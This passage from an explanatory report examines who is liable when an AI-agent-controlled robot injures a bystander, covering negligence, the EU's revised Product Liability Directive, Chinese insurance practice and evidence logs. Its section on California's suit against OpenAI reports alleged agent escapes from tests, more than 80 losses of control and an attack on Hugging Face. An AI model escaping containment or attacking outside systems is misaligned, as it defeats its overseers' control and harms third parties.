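Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of injury without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a solid barrier costs $200 per show and would prevent an injury that otherwise happens at one show in 500, with an average loss of $150,000. The expected loss without the barrier is $300 per show, so the operator should have put it up. Courts rarely do this sum literally, and nobody knows *P* for a new kind of robot.

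An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work. An agent is not an employee, so the woman would normally look for a careless decision by a person. For example, the hire company may have let the agent choose kicks near a crowd, or carried on after a near miss. The shopping centre may have let visitors stand too close. It would be harder to show that the agent's developer was careless if the developer didn't know anybody had connected its model to a robot.

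Strict liability traditionally covers activities such as blasting with explosives. In most places it probably doesn't cover a robot show unless legislators extend it. The case for extending it is that the operator profits from the show and controls the risk, while the passer-by gains nothing. The main objection is that careful operators would also have to pay, which could discourage robots that injure fewer people than the machines they replace. That objection is weaker for a kicking display than for a robot that does dangerous work.

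A robot is a product, but US courts have not settled whether an AI model is one. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes two product liability counts among its ten, which The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes as the most consequential part of the case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports on another suit, brought by a woman who was not the user. She alleges that the chatbot worsened a man's delusions and helped him plan violence, and is suing for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. If courts accept such claims from people harmed by somebody else's use of a model, bystanders will have an easier case against an agent's developer.

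### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) defines software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in a data centre, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a robot maker who builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in it.

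The injured person doesn't have to be a customer, so the passer-by can claim. Compensation covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Companies can't claim, and purely financial losses don't count. A dentist who loses an hour of appointments because of a radio test therefore can't claim under the Directive, but may be able to under other national laws.

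A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable behaviour, including that of children, and any ability the product has to learn after it is sold. A warning does not excuse an otherwise defective product. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so the agent's developer can't avoid liability just by saying that nobody predicted the kick.

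The four possible defendants are in quite different positions:

- The robot maker is liable for a defective robot. It also answers for a defective agent that it supplied or agreed to, but merely giving the robot a programming interface does not count as agreeing.
- The agent's developer is liable if the agent itself is defective, even if the hire company connected it without the robot maker's consent. The developer could reply that the public is not entitled to expect a general-purpose model to move a robot safely without a protective stop.
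- The hire company is not liable under the Directive just for using a product. It can count as a manufacturer if it develops its own control software, or if it substantially modifies the robot and puts it into service. Connecting an agent might be such a modification, by the same test as in the Machinery Regulation.
- The shopping centre is normally outside the Directive, so the woman would have to rely on national negligence law.

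If the robot maker and the agent's developer are both liable to an injured bystander for €40,000, she can collect the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes her.

The Directive also makes her case easier to prove:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court then requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and can order it to present technical material in an understandable form.
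2. If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
3. If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
4. If the case is still too complex to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.
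5. The defendant can try to rebut each presumption.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. It generally can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software still under its control. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, as someone who climbed over a cordon might be.

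The new product liability rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's legal summary *Liability for defective products*. A robot sold in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive unless a later substantial modification legally makes it a new product.

Member states also have until 9 December to change their own laws, and they have moved at different speeds. *Transposition Time Updates*, from the law firm CMS, reports in its title the first national adoption at the new year, and suggests that countries that had not started may have been waiting to see how the first ones managed. Germany's parliament held its first reading on 4 March 2026, and the law is due to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). The law firm Covington (2025) expects the new rules to lead to more claims.

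If a country implements the Directive late, the passer-by would be worse off, because she generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. A court would still have to interpret the existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible.

### Liability and insurance for robot shows in China

Chinese lawyers and insurers are already dealing with such injuries. 胡 interviewed Luo Sikai, a lawyer in Fujian, about the girl a robot kicked at the Xiangyang science museum. In Luo's view, the museum had a duty to keep visitors safe because it manages a public place. If the company that ran the exhibition employed the person at the controls, that company would be directly liable. The museum would have supplementary liability and could recover from the company what it paid. The robot's brand would owe nothing unless there was evidence of a defect.

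The dispute took more than nine months to settle, even though that order of responsibility seems clear enough. Luo says it can be hard to identify who is responsible and to divide the blame, and that the parties may try to pass it to one another. An agent would add another company to the dispute and raise the question of whether the software or its operator chose the movement.

Luo compares robot injuries with car accidents and sees fault as the basis of liability in both. After a car crash, Chinese police issue a report that assigns responsibility. But robot injuries usually have no trusted outside investigator, so a victim who can't reach a settlement has to sue. An independent investigator would help even if the law stayed the same, because the victim would no longer depend on an account from the companies that might have to pay.

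Insurance could at least ensure that money is available. An insurance employee, whom Hu calls Wang Yan, says her company offers cover for injuries and property damage that robots cause to third parties. She describes the product as immature. Robots and their uses vary so much that it is hard to assign fault and assess losses, and her company negotiates most policies individually. It works mainly with leading manufacturers. Rental businesses are more eager to buy the cover, but few have. China had about 153,000 companies connected with robot rental in April 2026.

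Insurers normally set a price from past claims, and Luo says robots have almost no claims history. Even if an insurer had records of 1,000 shows without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about three injuries per 1,000 shows, by the same rule that gave 3,000 flight hours for drones. If an average claim costs 50,000 yuan, the expected cost per show could be between almost nothing and about 150 yuan.

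More shows would narrow that range if the robots stayed the same, but manufacturers change their hardware and algorithms quickly, so last year's record may be of little use in judging this year's robots. Luo also doubts that manufacturers will always share their data with insurers. Agents make this worse, because an operator can replace the AI model without touching the robot. One faulty update could also cause injuries at many shows on the same day, and insurers prefer independent risks.

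An insurer could reduce its uncertainty by requiring a solid barrier and a tested protective stop. The insurer can inspect both without understanding the agent, and neither changes when the operator installs a new model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Defendants in negligence cases often argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. That may seem especially convincing when an AI agent causes the harm, because even its developer can't reliably predict what it will do next. A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may test this argument.

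On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The complaint also objects to outsiders having to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments.

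*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, who replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

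That reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it hardly makes the harm less foreseeable if every laboratory knows that agents escape from tests. In negligence law, a defendant usually has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. An operator whose agent has already exceeded its power limit in a bench test would therefore find it hard to call later interference a surprise. But if foreseeability is read very broadly, almost any harm by an agent would qualify, which would bring negligence close to strict liability.

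The case may not settle the question for injured bystanders. California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which protect the public in general, and it could win on the allegedly misleading safety statements alone. It is seeking court orders, the return of improperly obtained money and any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the orders and profits probably matter more. Lawyers for an injured person would certainly read a trial court's ruling, but it would not bind other courts.

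### The records an injured person needs

The passer-by with the broken wrist can describe the kick, but she can't tell whether the agent ordered it. Most of the records that could show this belong to the companies she might sue.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool calls | What the operator asked for and which movement the agent chose | Operator, perhaps also the agent's developer |
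| Device gate log | Which commands the gate allowed, and under which rules | Operator |
| Joint positions and fault codes | Whether the robot carried out the command correctly | Operator or robot maker |
| Safety sensor log | When the sensor detected her and when the stop began | Operator |
| Software versions and settings | Whether somebody had changed the model, robot or safety limits | Operator, robot maker and agent's developer |
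| Video | Where she and the robot were | Venue |
| Risk assessments and earlier incidents | What each company knew beforehand | Each company |

If the agent requested a wave but the joint positions show a kick, the fault probably lies in the robot or the driver that translated the command. If the agent requested a kick and the robot performed it correctly, the woman should look at the agent and at the operator who made kicks available. If the sensor log shows that the robot detected her two seconds before the kick and didn't stop, the protective stop is probably at fault.

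These comparisons work only if the clocks agree. A kick takes less than a second, so if the camera's clock and the robot's differ by two seconds, it could be impossible to tell whether the bystander came into reach before or after the command. The operator should synchronise the clocks and store the logs on a computer that the agent can't write to. The agent's own explanation for the kick is much weaker evidence than the command it sent, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

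Under the new Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it lacks logging that EU or national law requires. This gives manufacturers a good reason to include a recorder, but only where the law requires one. The duty to disclose evidence applies to the defendant in a product liability claim, so if the woman sues only the robot maker, national rules determine whether she can get the operator's tool calls or the shopping centre's video. She should therefore ask all four companies in writing, within days, to keep their records, because many camera systems record over old footage.

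A neighbour whose alarm fails during a radio test has even less evidence to start with, because the signal leaves no visible trace. To link the failure to the test, the neighbour needs the time, frequency and power of each transmission, and preferably a recording from a receiver outside the test area. Unlike a CBRS base station, a laboratory's software-defined radio leaves no such record unless its operator creates one.
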